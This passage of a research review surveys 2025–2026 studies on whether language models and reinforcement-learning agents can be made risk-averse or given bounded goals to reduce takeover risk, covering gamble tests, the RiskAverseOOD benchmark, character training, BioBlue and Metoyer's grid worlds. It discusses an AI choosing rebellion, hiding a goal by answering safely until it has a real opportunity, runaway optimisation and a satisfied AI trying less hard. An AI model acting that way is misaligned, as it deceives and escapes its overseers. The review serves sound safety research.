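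Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models simply calculate which option has the higher expected value. Older models came closer to neutrality when they could see all the options together or reason before answering, both of which make the calculation easier. If Mikaelson and colleagues are right, the results show how models solve a problem about tokens, and the models might have goals of any shape or no goals at all.

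Larger stakes made the leading models more cautious. In another test, each gamble gave an even chance of half or one and a half times its average value. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the average was $10, but when it was $10 million, the model would give up about 8% of the average to avoid the gamble. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 would give up about 15%, and Claude Sonnet 5 about 24%. An agent with logarithmic utility would give up 13% at any stakes, and one with a utility of −1/*w* would give up 25%. The logarithm is unbounded and −1/*w* is bounded, so a difference of this size could separate agents with bounded and unbounded utility, but only if the pattern continues far beyond $10 million, and nobody knows whether it does. None of these models is close to Thornley and MacAskill's target. With α at 0.01, an agent would swap the $10 million gamble for barely more than its worst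 outcome, $5 million.

Mikaelson and colleagues also point out that they haven't separated a dislike of risk from a declining interest in further money. In some of their scenarios, models showed something more like a concern for needs. When a low result would force a bridge to close or cause a bank to be seized, models treated the threshold as one they must not cross, and rewording the question hardly changed their answers. Small changes in wording had much more effect when a low result just meant less revenue or fewer trips.

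A low bid in the St Petersburg coin game also doesn't prove that a model's utility is bounded, because the model may just have learned that sensible answers to such questions are usually small numbers. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) tested 28 models on the game. Most bid small amounts, as people do, but their reasoning didn't consistently resemble human reasoning.

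### Can training make a model risk-averse?

Developers can safely train a model only on small gambles, but if it ever has a chance to take over, its attitude to enormous ones is what matters. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) introduced the RiskAverseOOD benchmark to test whether caution learned on small gambles carries over to enormous ones. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then offered it astronomical prizes, with a safe option that represented cooperating with humans and a risky one that represented rebellion.

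| Method | Chose the safe option at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Activation steering (altering the model's internal activity as it runs) | 39% |
| Preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers) | 52% |
| Fine-tuning on worked examples | 70% |
| The same, with some questions where the best options are tied | 70% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models. Remarkably, training on such small sums affected choices about prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger, but a safeguard that fails in nearly a third of cases isn't reliable. The prizes were also imaginary. A model can learn to answer as B would without acquiring B's goals, and an AI that already had a goal like L's would have reason to give the same answers until it had a real opportunity to pursue that goal.

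Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to instil a more general disposition. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained four models to behave as though they were always given such a description. The training included no multiple-choice gambles with stated probabilities. When the researchers changed the format of the test, for example by requiring the model to act through a software tool, the best versions of two Qwen models chose correctly in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the original format. But on two of Google's Gemma models, the older methods did at least as well.

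Character training had side effects too. One Gemma model became more cautious than intended and refused every favourable gamble in a test of its caution. All four models also came to favour immediate rewards more than before. This could complicate deals with such AIs, since a promise of payment years from now would be worth less to them.

### Bounded targets over many steps

Even if a model gives the right answer about a single gamble, it may not stop once it has enough when it has to act repeatedly. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in simple 100-step simulations. In one, the model had to keep two quantities near their targets and lost points for any large deviation in either direction. In another, it divided up to ten units per step between two totals that started at 110 and 120, with logarithmic rewards. At the start,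 adding one unit to the smaller total earned 0.91 points and adding it to the larger earned 0.83, and the model also lost points if it let the totals drift apart.

The models often behaved sensibly for dozens of steps, then began increasing one quantity without limit and neglecting the other, even though this lost them points. Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to runaway optimisation. But they also observed that the models tended to copy their own earlier actions, which could produce the same pattern without any insatiable goal. Both models are far weaker than those available in late 2026. The experiment is better evidence that a model can fail to follow a bounded goal it was given than that it secretly has an unbounded one.

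Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested bounded rewards in agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. In a small grid world, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also had three artificial needs (to explore, to pick things up and to open doors) and got a reward for relieving them, capped at a total of 0.75 per attempt. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs, but in only 2 of 80 when Metoyer added an action that reset all the needs at once. In a second grid world, they learned the task in all 20 runs without this action and in none of 20 with it.

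The agents trained with the reset action earned a total reward of only about 0.7, and their behaviour was close to random. The best strategy, resetting the needs once or twice and then reaching the goal, would have earned at least 1.46, so satiation does not explain their poor performance. The cap limited what they could gain from the reset action, but it didn't stop that action from interfering with their learning. The agents learned the task in only 3 of 20 runs when each reset carried a penalty of 0.01, but in all 20 when the penalty was 0.1.

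These agents are much simpler than language models, and they could relieve their own needs at any time. Under Redwood Research's proposal, developers would control the reward, withhold it from an AI they caught misbehaving, and give extra reward for good work. Redwood Research still acknowledges that a satisfied AI might try less hard, and suggests testing for this before using the method widely.
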